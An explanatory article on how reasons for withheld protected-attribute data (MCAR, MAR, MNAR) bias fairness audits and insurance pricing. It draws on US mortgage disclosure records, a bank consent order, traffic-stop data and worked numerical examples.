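# When people withhold a protected characteristic: how the reasons for missing data bias fairness audits and pricing models

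## What an audit needs to know, and the three ways data can be missing

A fairness audit compares decisions, prices or errors between groups, usually groups that anti-discrimination law protects, such as sexes, ethnicities, or people with and without a disability. The auditor therefore has to know who belongs to which group. Suppose a lender asks applicants for their ethnicity but makes the question optional, and 60 in every 100 answer. The lender knows the income, address and loan decision of all 100, but it can compare refusal rates between ethnic groups only among the 60. The auditor then has to work out what can be concluded about all 100 from the 60 who answered.

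According to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025), most institutions that run audits lack complete demographic data because they never collected it, people declined to give it, or their records are inconsistent. *Awareness in Practice* (Rieke, Bogen and Ahmed, 2020) found that US law requires some companies to collect data such as race and prohibits others from doing so. UK insurers do not collect ethnicity data, according to Insurance Post's *Citizens Advice sounds alarm on car insurance 'ethnicity penalty'*. So when Citizens Advice, a consumer group, raised concerns that people from minority ethnic backgrounds were paying £307 more on average for motor insurance, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had no data on individual customers' ethnicity. It instead merged 6 million policies with official ethnicity figures for local areas of 1,000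 to 3,000 residents, which show the ethnic makeup of a customer's area but not the customer's own ethnicity.

When only some people answer, analysts usually drop everyone else, which statisticians call complete-case analysis or listwise deletion. Lin and Liu (2026) found in *When Listwise Deletion Works* that 80 of 158 sampled political science articles stated or implied that they used it. Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues reported in *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) that the common fairness toolkits of the time either removed rows or columns with gaps or relied on users to have done so already. Whether dropping people does harm depends on why they did not answer.

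### Notation and two measures of disparity

Four symbols describe the lender's file.

- A is the protected attribute, with A = a for members of group A and A = b for members of group B.
- X stands for the other data that the firm records for everyone, such as income, postcode or the channel through which the person applied.
- Y is the outcome or decision under comparison, with Y = 1 if the event happened (the lender refused the loan, the driver made a claim) and Y = 0 if it did not.
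- R is the disclosure indicator, with R = 1 if the firm has the person's attribute on record and R = 0 if it is missing.

The people with R = 1 form the disclosed subset. Notation varies in the literature. Insurance papers often write D for the attribute, and some statistical papers set R to 1 when the value is missing.

Measures of group fairness fall into two families, as *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) sets out: some use only what a model predicts or decides, and others compare the prediction with what actually happened. A disparity in outcome rates belongs to the simpler family:

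P(Y = 1 | A = b) − P(Y = 1 | A = a)

If the lender refuses 30% of applicants in group B and 20% in group A, the disparity is 10 percentage points.

A disparity in error rates also needs the model's prediction, written Ŷ. For false positives, meaning people for whom the model wrongly predicted the event, it is

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a)

If an insurer's model predicts a claim for 15% of the claim-free drivers in group B and 10% of those in group A, the disparity in false-positive rates is 5 percentage points. Replacing Y = 0 with Y = 1 gives the disparity in true-positive rates. With more than two groups, Tomar subtracts the lowest group rate from the highest. For two groups, this gives the same number without its sign. The sign is worth keeping because it shows which group has the higher rate.

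### Why leaving the attribute out does not help

A firm may leave the attribute out of its model by choice, or sometimes because the law requires it. European rules, for example, bar insurers from using gender as a rating factor. The model can still treat the groups differently, because other variables stand in for the attribute. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) names ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as features that can carry the same information as the attribute. It separates simple proxies, where one feature is enough to reveal the group, from complex ones, where several features reveal it only in combination. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives a person's browsing history as an example of a complex proxy.

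The mechanism is a matter of arithmetic. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, write the expected claims of a customer with rating factors X as an average over the groups (they use an integral, which for a finite number of groups is a sum):

E[Y | X] = Σ E[Y | X, A] × P(A | X), summed over the values of A

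Here Y is the amount claimed. The left-hand side does not include the attribute, but its value depends on P(A | X), the chance that someone with these rating factors belongs to each group. Suppose drivers in group A cost £400 a year on average and drivers in group B £600, wherever they live. The price that ignores the attribute is then £420 in a postcode where 10% of drivers belong to group B, and £540 in one where 70% do. The whole £120 gap comes from the ethnic mix of the two postcodes.

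Removing this effect also requires the protected attribute. The remedy Lindholm and colleagues describe starts by estimating expected claims separately for each group, but they expect that an insurer will generally be unable to collect an attribute as sensitive as ethnicity for every contract. Checking for the effect requires the attribute too, since neither disparity can be calculated without A.

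### MCAR, MAR and MNAR

The three standard categories of missing data are based on Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), which examined when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to be missing. Each category is a claim about how disclosure relates to the other variables. In the statements below, ⊥ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "among people with the same values of".

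Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) if

R ⊥ (A, X, Y)

Everyone then has the same chance of appearing in the disclosed subset, whatever their group, records or outcome. A software fault that wiped the ethnicity field for a random 40% of applicants would produce such data.

Data are missing at random (MAR) if

R ⊥ A | (X, Y)

Data are missing at random (MAR) when the chance of disclosing may vary with anything the firm records for everyone, but does not vary with the protected attribute among people whose records are the same. Suppose 80% of online applicants and 40% of telephone applicants state their ethnicity. The data are MAR if the lender records the channel and all groups within each channel answer at the same rate. Data are also MAR if refused applicants answer a follow-up survey less often than accepted ones and nothing else affects whether people answer, because the lender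 knows the decision in every case. In an audit of error rates, the recorded data X include the prediction Ŷ.

Data are missing not at random (MNAR) if that conditional independence fails. For example, among applicants with identical records, 70% of group A might answer but only 50% of group B, because members of group B fear that the firm could use the answer against them. An unrecorded cause of withholding that is correlated with the attribute can also make data MNAR. Suppose people who have met discrimination elsewhere tend to withhold, such experiences are more common in group B, and the firm has no record of them. Disclosure then still varies with the attribute among people with the same X and Y. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) uses a slightly stricter definition, under which MAR also requires R to be independent of every unrecorded variable, given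 the recorded ones.

The category therefore depends partly on what the firm records. If recent immigrants withhold more often than others, and length of residence accounts for the whole difference in withholding rates between groups, the data are MAR when the file includes length of residence but can be MNAR when it doesn't.

"Missing at random" (MAR) is a poor name, because the condition allows disclosure to follow a strong pattern. The name also invites the serious mistake of dropping people whose data are incomplete. Under MAR, an analysis based on the likelihood (the probability of the recorded data under a model) can ignore the process that caused the gaps. But it must include all the observed data, as Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) state in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, so the records of people who withheld their ethnicity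 have to stay in.

Authors also use these terms differently. Seaman, Galati and colleagues point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) that Rubin's definition of MAR applied only to the pattern of missing data that occurred, while most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred, as the independence statements above do. Rubin's 1976 paper also did not use the term MCAR. It described observed data as "observed at random", a condition that together with MAR amounts to a version of MCAR.

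### When the missing item is the group

Much familiar advice about missing data concerns missing outcomes, such as those of patients who leave a trial or survey respondents who skip the main question. In the audit, the outcome is recorded for everyone, but the protected attribute that defines the groups is missing for some people. Lin and Liu show that this difference changes how the missing data are classified. They study the effect of a treatment on an outcome, and the treatment in their analysis corresponds to the protected attribute in an audit.

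| What the chance of a gap depends on | Gap in the outcome | Gap in the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| The attribute only | MAR | MNAR |
| The outcome only | MNAR | MAR |

In each row of the table, the label differs between the columns, but dropping incomplete records has the same consequences. In Lin and Liu's analysis, a correctly specified complete-case regression remains sound if missingness depends only on the treatment and the covariates, but this is no longer guaranteed if missingness depends on the outcome. An auditor who has learned that MAR is safe and MNAR is dangerous could therefore get both rows wrong.

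A condition from Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues, in *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), explains why. They studied lending data that lack the entire row for each applicant whom the lender turned down, and asked when group rates calculated from the remaining rows equal the true ones. Carried over to disclosure, the requirement for outcome rates is

Y ⊥ R | A

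and for error rates it is Ŷ ⊥ R | (Y, A). Within each group, in other words, the people who disclose must have the same outcomes, or the same errors, as the people who do not. If disclosure depends on the group alone, outcome rates meet this requirement and the disclosed subset gives the right disparity, even though the data are MNAR and the subset misstates the sizes of the groups. If refused applicants disclose less often, the requirement fails and the refusal rates in the disclosed subset are wrong, even though the data are MAR.

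Multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with values drawn from a fitted model, normally assumes MAR in standard software. In one of Lin and Liu's simulations, a covariate was missing for a quarter of 20,000 observations, and the chance of a gap depended on the missing value itself. Complete-case estimates centred on the true effect of 1, while multiple imputation estimates were slightly too high, averaging 1.057.

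The auditor has one advantage over Goel and colleagues' lender. When people withhold their ethnicity, only their ethnicity is missing, and the auditor still has their X and Y. Any correction under MAR has to use those records.

### What the recorded data can and cannot settle

An auditor can test whether data are MCAR. If disclosure were unrelated to everything, people who answered and people who did not would have similar incomes, postcodes and refusal rates, apart from chance differences. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues applied a standard test to three datasets popular in fairness research, covering census incomes, reoffending and Titanic passengers, and rejected MCAR in all three. The missing values were in variables such as occupation and age, not race or sex. Passing the test would not prove that data are MCAR, because disclosure could still depend on an attribute unrelated to everything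 else in the file.

Telling MAR from MNAR is much harder, because both can produce the same recorded data. Suppose there are 100 refused applicants whose records are identical apart from ethnicity. Sixty disclosed their ethnicity, 45 of them in group A and 15 in group B, and 40 left the question blank. If the data are MAR, the 40 split in the same proportions as the 60, into 30 in group A and 10 in group B, so 60% of each group disclosed. If instead 10 of the 40 are in group A and 30 in group B, then 82% of group A disclosed (45 of 55) but only 33% of group B (15 of 45), and the data are MNAR.

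Molenberghs and colleagues proved that for every MNAR model fitted to incomplete data, there is a MAR model that fits the observed data equally well but makes different predictions about the missing data. Tests of MAR against MNAR assume that the chosen MNAR model is correct, which analysts can check only against the observed data. Mohan and Pearl showed that, under their definition, MAR has testable consequences if and only if more than one variable has missing values, so a firm missing only ethnicity data cannot test it this way. A firm with incomplete answers on both ethnicity and disability could check whether people's stated disability is related to whether they withheld their ethnicity, after accounting for the variables recorded for everyone. A relationship would refute MAR, but finding none would not confirm it.

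Statisticians call a quantity *identified* when the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it (Mohan and Pearl use the word "recoverable"). In the example, the data alone put the number of refused applicants in group B anywhere from 15 to 55, and assuming MAR identifies it as 25. The refusal rate of group B depends on this count, so it isn't identified either without an assumption about the 40 blanks. Assumptions other than MAR can also work. If disclosure depends on the group alone, the disparity in refusal rates is identified even though the data are MNAR, because the disclosed subset already gives the right rate for each group.

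Collecting more data of the same kind would not help. With 10,000 refused applicants instead of 100, the file would hold 4,500 answers from group A, 1,500 from group B and 4,000 blanks, and group B's share could still be anything from 15% to 55%.

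## Finding out why people do not disclose

An auditor cannot distinguish MAR from MNAR using the recorded data alone, so they have to find out how the blanks arose. The entry in the field may not show this. In 2020, Bank of America recorded many mortgage applicants as having chosen not to state their race or ethnicity, but according to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2023), many of the bank's loan officers had not asked.

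In 2013, the bank found that about 13% of applications in its branch-based lending lacked the information, compared with roughly 10% at other large banks. It began to monitor individual officers every month, and the companywide rate fell from 13% to 6% by early 2016. The bank then stopped monitoring, and the rate rose to 17% by the start of 2020. It later identified about 400 officers who had recorded a refusal on every application they took over a three-month period. The rate dropped quickly once the bank resumed monitoring, retrained staff and began recording calls. The bank paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. Applicants' willingness to answer is unlikely to have changed each time the bank started or stopped monitoring, so staff probably produced a large share of the recorded refusals.

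### Routes to a blank

The table lists seven ways in which a field can end up blank, and the kind of missing data that each tends to produce.

| Route | Example | Likely kind |
|---|---|---|
| Never asked | An insurer's form has no ethnicity question | No disclosed subset exists |
| Asked only in some channels | The online form asks but the telephone script does not | MAR, if the file records the channel |
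| Refused | The applicant ticks "prefer not to say" | Often MNAR |
| Skipped | The applicant overlooks an optional question | Close to MCAR, but MNAR if people skip because no category fits them |
| Entered by staff | An officer records a refusal without asking | MAR if the officer does this to everyone and the file names the officer, MNAR if it depends on the applicant's group |
| Lost in a merge | Software fails to match a person's name across two files | MCAR if failures are random, possibly MNAR if some groups' names match less often |
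| Barred by law | A lender may not ask about race | No disclosed subset exists for that product |

Most datasets have values missing for several reasons, so a firm should record each reason under its own code. In US mortgage data, for example, a lender that buys a loan from another lender may leave out the borrower's details. Richardson (2024), in *Mortgage Market Analysis*, found that over 90% of purchased loans in 2023 lacked demographic data, compared with about 12% of loans that lenders reported making themselves. Analysing the two groups together would mix borrowers' decisions not to disclose with lenders' use of a reporting exemption.

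In the second row of the table, the data are still MAR if the lender never asks telephone applicants. But the auditor then has no answers from those applicants, and can fill in their missing values only by assuming that patterns among online applicants also hold for them.

### What firms may ask

US federal credit law restricts lenders from asking about an applicant's race, with home mortgages among the few exceptions (*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, 2025). An auditor of other consumer loans may therefore have no records in which applicants disclosed their race. Rieke and colleagues found companies in employment, credit and healthcare that collect or infer sensitive attributes without being legally required to.

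The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) requires lenders to ask mortgage applicants for their race, ethnicity and sex, and lets applicants decline. If someone declines in person, the lender must try to fill in the answer from the person's appearance or surname, as the CFPB explains in a post on inaccurate reporting. If someone declines online, by post or by telephone, the lender records that the applicant did not provide the information. Properly recorded refusals therefore come from remote applicants, while some of the answers for in-person applicants are guesses by staff. Lenders still report this data, and the CFPB has announced the release of their records for 2025.

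The rules have also changed, which complicates comparisons between years. In the late 1990s, according to *Missing Race Data in HMDA* (Dietrich, 2001), banks did not have to ask telephone applicants their race. The Bank of America order, which covers 2016 onwards, treats failing to ask them as a violation.

Andrus and Villeneuve write in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in effect lets firms collect data such as race, religion and sexuality only under strict conditions of meaningful consent. They add that most legal teams, unsure whether asking is acceptable, advise against collecting such data unless the law requires it. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, permitted providers of high-risk AI systems to process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations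 process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of treatment, and gives people a right to object in writing. These provisions do not oblige customers to supply the data, so a European firm that asks can still expect refusals.

### Who is missing from US mortgage records

Dietrich, an economist at a US bank regulator, examined HMDA records from 1993 to 1999. The figures below are percentages of all applications for conventional loans (those without government insurance) on owner-occupied homes. Dietrich counted the answer "other" as missing.

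| Loan purpose | Race missing, 1993 | Race missing, 1999 | Missing through mail, phone or internet, 1993 | Missing through mail, phone or internet, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home purchase | 11.4% | 19.1% | 3.7% | 9.9% |
| Home improvement | 16.9% | 31.9% | 14.3% | 29.8% |
| Refinance | 12.0% | 38.8% | 6.0% | 30.2% |

In refinancing, the rate of missing race data rose by 26.8 percentage points, and remote applications account for 24.2 of them. Most of the increase therefore came from the application channel, which a lender can record.

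More recent figures are lower for refinancing, but they cover completed loans on principal residences, not applications. In the CFPB's *2023 Mortgage Market Activity and Trends* (2024), the share of home purchase loans without race data rose every year, from 12.0% in 2018 to 15.6% in 2023. For refinance loans, it rose from 16.3% in 2018 to 20% in 2022, then fell to 19.1% in 2023.

A small number of lenders produce most of these blanks. The CFPB found that half of lenders include demographic data in at least 94.3% of their records each year, while outlier lenders, which tend to be large, supplied 79% of the records without it from 2018 to 2022. In 2022, more than 7,000 loan officers reported that applicants had not provided the information in at least 95% of the applications they handled. The CFPB called such rates implausible and suggested that some officers and application forms may misreport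 or discourage answers. The lender and the loan officer belong in an auditor's recorded data X.

Applications without race data also tend to have worse outcomes. In 1999, according to Dietrich, 56% of refinance applications with race data ended in a loan, compared with 24% of those without. Lenders denied 19% of those with race data and 34% of those without. For home purchases, the denial rates were almost equal, at 29% and 28%, but applicants withdrew 13% of the applications without race data and 6% of the others. In *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process*, Meehan and Park (2025) studied over 37 million applications from 2018 to 2024. Applicants who did not disclose their race still faced elevated risks of an unsuccessful application after controls for applicant, loan, lender and neighbourhood characteristics.

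Evidence on the race of applicants with missing race data is much weaker. Dietrich found that counties with larger Black and Hispanic populations had higher rates of missing race data, especially for home purchase and refinance loans. But county data cannot show whether Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely to have missing data or whether everyone in those counties was. Dietrich's model also did not control for creditworthiness, and an earlier study he cites, which covered ten metropolitan areas, found that missing data was spread fairly evenly across racial groups.

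Later evidence on income suggests the opposite. NCRC's *The Critical Need to Address Missing Data in HMDA*, from a US coalition that campaigns for fair lending, reported an income of $180,000 on 2021 records without race data, compared with $157,000 for Asian borrowers, the next highest group. It suggested that White and Asian borrowers might be overrepresented in the records without race data. Richardson also found that borrowers without demographic data in 2023 tended to be more affluent. In the late 1990s, however, refinance applicants without race data had incomes about $11,000 lower than other refinance applicants, while home purchase applicants without it had higher incomes than their counterparts. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a finding about who withholds data for one product or decade applies to another.

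### Reasons for withholding

Fear of discrimination can make data MNAR, because this fear is likely to be more common in some groups than in others. Dietrich suggested that minority applicants might not volunteer their race because they feared that lenders would use it against them. Andrus and Villeneuve point out that a firm that holds someone's demographic data can still use it to discriminate, and that laws against this are hard to enforce in individual cases.

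If privacy concerns lead people in every group to object to the question at the same rate, among people with the same records, the data are still missing at random (MAR). Andrus and Villeneuve note that asking the question can make people more aware of privacy and of what the firm might do with the answer. Mistrust may come from earlier treatment that the firm never recorded.

People may also leave a question blank because none of the categories fits them. Someone of mixed heritage may skip a list of single ethnicities, in which case disclosure depends directly on the attribute. US mortgage forms have offered more detailed options since 2018, and Richardson reports that over 80% of Asian applicants and 55% of Hispanic applicants used them in 2023. NCRC took a similar figure for 2021 as a sign that blanks are due more to how lenders ask than to applicants' unwillingness to answer. But applicants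 identified in the data as Asian or Hispanic have a recorded answer to the broader question, so the figure is weak evidence about people who left that question blank.

Incentives also affect disclosure. According to Andrus and Villeneuve, asking people directly probably gives the most accurate labels, but many will not answer unless they have enough to gain or support the purpose. A disabled employee who needs adjustments at work has more reason to disclose than a disabled colleague who needs none. Drivers have a reason not to answer if they expect the answer to raise their premium. Either pattern would make the data missing not at random (MNAR) unless the firm recorded who needed adjustments or who expected a higher premium.

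These mechanisms are plausible, but Andrus and Villeneuve's paper is mainly an argument about the risks of collecting demographic data and does not estimate how many people withhold for each reason. Data may also be missing without the person having had any say. Andrus and Villeneuve note that during the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention requested patients' race, but state and local data collection often omitted it.

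### Missing race in traffic stops

Data can be missing because the staff who record it leave fields blank. Kher, Lee and Hardin (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Missingness in Traffic Stop Data*, analysed 88 sets of US police stop records. Race was missing in 99.9% of Seattle's records and 31% of Chicago's, but almost none of Los Angeles's. Laws in several states require officers to record the race they perceive without asking the driver, so an officer who expects the data to count against the police has an incentive to leave the field blank.

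The authors sorted each dataset into bins by date, hour or location and calculated a *conditional missingness rate* for each bin:

rate = records in the bin with the field blank ÷ all records in the bin

If one of five stops on a given day has no race recorded, the missing-data rate for race that day is 20%. The researchers then averaged the rates over up to 20 other common fields in the dataset and measured how strongly the average depended on the date, hour or location. If the data were missing completely at random (MCAR), the average would stay level apart from chance variation.

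Among eight datasets with at least 10% of values missing for race, searches or contraband, missingness rose over time in three, fell in two and stayed roughly level in three. It peaked in the early morning in all six datasets that recorded the hour. In Chicago it was higher in the city centre than in the suburbs, although location mattered little in the statewide datasets.

This is good evidence against MCAR, even without a formal test, but weaker evidence about race in particular, because the averages cover many fields. The paper calls some of the trends over time MNAR, but the file records the date of every stop, so a pattern by date is also compatible with MAR. The authors acknowledge that their method cannot test for MNAR directly. They base their case for it on evidence about how officers behave, which they set out in a causal graph.

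### Drawing disclosure as a graph

In a causal graph, each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. For an audit with withheld answers, the auditor draws A, X and Y with the arrows between them, then adds nodes for R and A*. A* is the value recorded in the file, which equals A when R = 1 and is blank when R = 0. The auditor then draws an arrow into R from everything that affects disclosure. Each arrow left out is an assumption, which the evidence on routes and reasons should support.

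A rule called d-separation turns the graph into statements about independence. A path between two variables may follow arrows in either direction. Holding a variable on the path fixed blocks the path, unless two arrows on the path point into that variable. A path containing such a variable is already blocked, and holding that variable or one of its effects fixed can open it. Two variables are independent, given the variables held fixed, if every path between them is blocked.

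Suppose ethnicity affects both the channel that people use and the lender's decision, and the channel affects both the decision and disclosure. With X as the channel, the arrows are

A → X, A → Y, X → Y, X → R

Two paths connect R to A: R ← X ← A and R ← X → Y ← A. Holding the channel, X, fixed blocks both, so the data are MAR. But within an ethnic group, the path Y ← X → R stays open, so the disclosed subset gives the wrong refusal rate for the group as a whole. Holding both the group and the channel fixed closes every path between Y and R, so the rate for each group within each channel is correct.

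The same reading gives the results below, provided that no unrecorded variable affects both disclosure and the outcome.

| Arrows into R | Outcome rate of each group in the disclosed subset |
|---|---|
| None | Right |
| From A only | Right |
| From X only | Right within each value of X, usually wrong overall |
| From Y, alone or with others | Usually wrong |

Goel and colleagues applied such graphs to lending files that omit rejected applicants, with the past lending decision in place of R. If an algorithm made those decisions from features in the file, the accepted applicants' records are enough to recover P(Y | X, A), the chance of repayment given a person's features and group, but not P(X), the mix of features among all applicants, because the features determined who is missing.

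When people make the decisions, they may use information that isn't in the file. Goel and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees whether a defendant's family has come to court. P(Y | X, A) can still be recovered if this unrecorded factor affects the outcome only through X, but not if it affects the outcome directly, however large the dataset is.

When people withhold only their ethnicity, the auditor can calculate P(X) from the file, but unrecorded factors can still bias the audit. Suppose people with a poor credit history withhold their ethnicity because they expect a refusal, and the lender refuses them because of that history. Refusal rates among the people who disclosed it will then be wrong, and adjusting for X will not correct them if the audit file leaves out credit history.

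If the lender asks on the application form and keeps the answer unchanged, the auditor can leave out the arrow from Y to R, because a decision cannot cause an answer that the applicant gave before it. Disclosure and the decision can still share a cause, such as credit history. If the lender asks in a survey after the decision, the auditor has to keep the arrow. Kher and colleagues include it for traffic stops, because officers may be careless about recording race when they do not carry out a search. They conclude that, in that graph, the true relationship between race and the outcome cannot be recovered from the data.

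The auditor should therefore check when each answer entered the system and whether it later changed. Abandoned applications need particular care, because someone who withdraws early may never reach the question. In its analysis of non-reporting, the CFPB kept only applications that lenders had approved or denied, because it expected those to have complete demographic information.

### Checks to run

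The simplest check is to compare disclosure rates by outcome. Kher and colleagues report counts of Black drivers, white drivers and drivers with no recorded race who were searched in Belmont County, Ohio. Officers had recorded the driver's race in 331 of the 335 cases where they found contraband (99%), but in only 1,896 of the 2,539 cases where they found nothing (75%).

A gap of this size rules out MCAR but does not by itself prove that the outcome affects disclosure. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of applicants in two groups and refuses 20% of group A and 30% of group B. If 70% of group A and 50% of group B disclose, regardless of the decision, then 58% of refused applicants and 61% of accepted ones disclose. This gap arises only because the groups differ in both their disclosure rates and their refusal rates.

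Outcome rates allow a sharper test of whether disclosure depends on group alone. If it does, people who withhold have the same outcome rate as people in their group who disclose. Apart from chance, the overall rate among people who withhold must then lie between the lowest and highest group rates among people who disclose. When officers in Belmont County searched drivers, they found contraband on 21% of Black drivers and 14% of white drivers, but on only 4 of the 647 drivers with no race recorded (0.6%). Unless nearly all of those 647 belonged to some other group with a rate close to zero, recording did not depend on race alone. A rate between 14% and 21% would have been consistent with recording that depended on race alone, but would not have proved it.

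To run the check, an auditor needs outcomes for people whose attribute is missing. In the California, New Jersey and Chicago data, records without race also lack the search result, so the auditor cannot make the comparison.

Comparing disclosure rates by channel, branch and member of staff helps show whether data are missing because of people's choices or the firm's procedures. If one loan officer's applicants all appear to refuse while a colleague's similar applicants nearly all answer, the first officer has probably not been asking. The Bank of America case shows why it is useful to repeat the comparison whenever a procedure changes. Equal disclosure rates across channels are less informative, since one group could still withhold more than another within every channel.

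Disclosure rates by area can show that disclosure is lower where more members of a group live. As with Dietrich's counties, this pattern is a reason to suspect that the group withholds more, but does not prove it. Smaller areas help because their residents are more alike, but some ambiguity remains as long as people from different groups live in the same area.

Another check compares group shares among applicants who disclose with an outside benchmark, such as a census. Suppose 60 of every 100 applicants disclose and 12 of those 60 are in group B, a share of 20%. If group B makes up 30% of all applicants, then 12 of its 30 members disclosed (40%), compared with 48 of the 70 in group A (69%). But the benchmark has to describe the people who applied. If the 30% describes local residents instead, group B may apply less often. Its true share of applicants could be 20%, in which case both groups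 disclose at 60%.

Richardson reported that 16.5% of the 2023 home purchase loans with demographic data went to Hispanic borrowers, close to the 17% Hispanic share of US adults. Richardson excluded records without demographic data to make the comparison with the census cleaner. The 16.5% figure would hold for all borrowers only if Hispanic people made up the same share of the excluded records, and Richardson found that the borrowers in those records differed from the rest in income, loan size and risk.

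If the firm sends reminders, the auditor can also compare people who answered at once with those who answered late. Suppose group B makes up 20% of the first answers, 26% of those after one reminder and 32% of those after two. The trend suggests that reluctance is more common in group B and that the group's share of people who never answered is higher still. This assumes that people who never answer are like late responders, only more reluctant. They may instead have a different reason, such as a firm objection to the question found in every group, and the auditor would need a follow-up survey to find out.

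## How withheld answers distort a measured disparity

An auditor who has some idea why people withhold a protected characteristic can work out how withholding affects the results from those who disclosed it. The auditor does this separately for each group, since either group's rate can be wrong.

### The error in one group's rate

In a complete-case analysis, the auditor takes the rate of adverse decisions, such as refused loans, among the members of a group who disclosed, and treats it as the rate for the whole group. The error is

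E[Y | A = a, R = 1] − E[Y | A = a] = Cov(Y, R | A = a) / P(R = 1 | A = a)

E is an average, which is a rate when the outcome is coded 0 or 1. The left-hand side is the rate among members of group a who disclosed, minus the rate among all its members. On the right, Cov(Y, R | A = a) is the covariance of the outcome and disclosure within the group. It is negative if people with adverse decisions disclose less often than others in their group, positive if they disclose more often, and zero if they disclose equally often. The divisor, P(R = 1 | A = a), is the share of the group that discloses, so the same covariance causes a larger error in a group where few people disclose.

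The formula follows from the definition of covariance:

Cov(Y, R | A = a) = E[YR | A = a] − E[Y | A = a] × P(R = 1 | A = a)

The product YR equals Y for people who disclosed and 0 for everyone else, so its average in group a is P(R = 1 | A = a) × E[Y | A = a, R = 1]. Substituting this and dividing by P(R = 1 | A = a) gives the error. The derivation requires no assumption about why people withhold, so the formula holds whether the data are MCAR, MAR or MNAR.

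For an outcome coded 0 or 1, the covariance is easy to calculate:

Cov(Y, R | A = a) = p(1 − p)(d₁ − d₀)

Here p is the group's true rate, d₁ is the disclosure rate among members who received an adverse decision, and d₀ is the disclosure rate among the other members.

Survey statisticians have long used a closely related formula that replaces R with each person's probability of responding. *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, by Flygare and Hedlin, credits it to Bethlehem's work from 1988 and notes that the covariance is hard to estimate because nonrespondents are missing from the data. An auditor can calculate the covariance of Y and R across the whole file, but not within a group, because the withholders' groups are unknown.

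The bias in the disparity is the error for group B minus the error for group A:

Cov(Y, R | A = b) / P(R = 1 | A = b) − Cov(Y, R | A = a) / P(R = 1 | A = a)

### Three cases with a known answer

The following cases are invented so that the true disparity is known, and their figures are calculated directly, not taken from a published study. Adverse decisions went to 600 of the 6,000 people in Group A (10%) and 800 of the 4,000 people in Group B (20%), so the true disparity is 10 percentage points.

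- In Case 1, disclosure depends on the group only. Group A discloses at 80% and group B at 50%, whatever the decision. Members of group B might trust the firm less, for example.
- In Case 2, disclosure depends on the outcome only. In both groups, 40% of people with an adverse decision disclose and 80% of the others do, as might happen if the firm asks in a survey after the decision.
- In Case 3, disclosure depends on both. Group A discloses at 80% throughout, but in group B only 30% of people with an adverse decision disclose, against 55% of the others.

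| | Everyone | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: people in the data | 6,000 | 4,800 | 4,560 | 4,800 |
| Group A: adverse decisions | 600 | 480 | 240 | 480 |
| Group A: adverse rate | 10.0% | 10.0% | 5.3% | 10.0% |
| Group B: people in the data | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,880 | 2,000 |
| Group B: adverse decisions | 800 | 400 | 320 | 240 |
| Group B: adverse rate | 20.0% | 20.0% | 11.1% | 12.0% |
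| Disparity, in points | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| Group B's share of the data | 40.0% | 29.4% | 38.7% | 29.4% |

The formula gives the same results. For group B in Case 3, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.30 − 0.55) = −0.04. Dividing by the group's disclosure rate of 0.5 gives an error of −8 points, so the measured rate is 12% instead of the true 20%.

The measured disparity in Case 1 is exactly right, even though the data are MNAR. In Case 2 the data are MAR, but the measured disparity is little more than half its true size because disclosure is correlated with the outcome within each group. The auditor can still correct the Case 2 estimate, for instance by weighting.

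The disclosed subset in Case 1 has too few members of group B, so estimating the adverse rate for all customers from that subset gives 12.9% instead of 14%.

Cases 1 and 3 have the same disclosure rates, 80% in group A and 50% in group B. An auditor who compared the group shares with a perfect external benchmark would therefore get identical results in both, although the measured disparity is correct in one case and a fifth of its true size in the other. The auditor could distinguish the cases with the earlier check on withholders' outcomes, because the withholders' adverse rate lies between the two group rates among disclosers in Case 1 (16.3%) but well above both in Case 3 (21.3%).

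The 2-point disparity in Case 3 is correct for the 6,800 people who disclosed, but the auditor would be wrong to present it as the disparity among all 10,000. Epidemiologists make a similar distinction. According to *Validity of Complete Case Analysis Depends on the Target Population* (2024), if data on background characteristics are missing only for people outside the population of interest, complete-case estimates of a treatment's effect are unbiased unless missingness is associated with the outcome.

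### When the two errors cancel

If both groups' rates are wrong by the same amount, the measured disparity is still correct. But the errors can differ even when both groups follow the same pattern of disclosure. In Case 2, the error is −4.7 points in group A and −8.9 points in group B. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.09 in group A and 0.16 in group B, so the same difference in disclosure produces a larger error in group B, where adverse decisions are more common.

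The bias can also exaggerate a disparity. Suppose group A behaves as in Case 1, but members of group B who were turned down want the decision examined, so 80% of them disclose, compared with 40% of the rest of the group. Group B's measured rate is then 33.3%, and the disparity is 23.3 points instead of 10.

Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination offer a rare chance to measure such errors because official counts provide a benchmark. The people missing from these surveys didn't respond at all, rather than withholding one answer, but the same formula applies. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) examined a large US survey that recruited respondents through Facebook. From February to May 2021, the survey's median error was 18 percentage points for the overall vaccination rate but only −3 points for the difference between women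 and men. Most of the error cancelled in the comparison, but the survey still understated how much higher the vaccination rate was among women.

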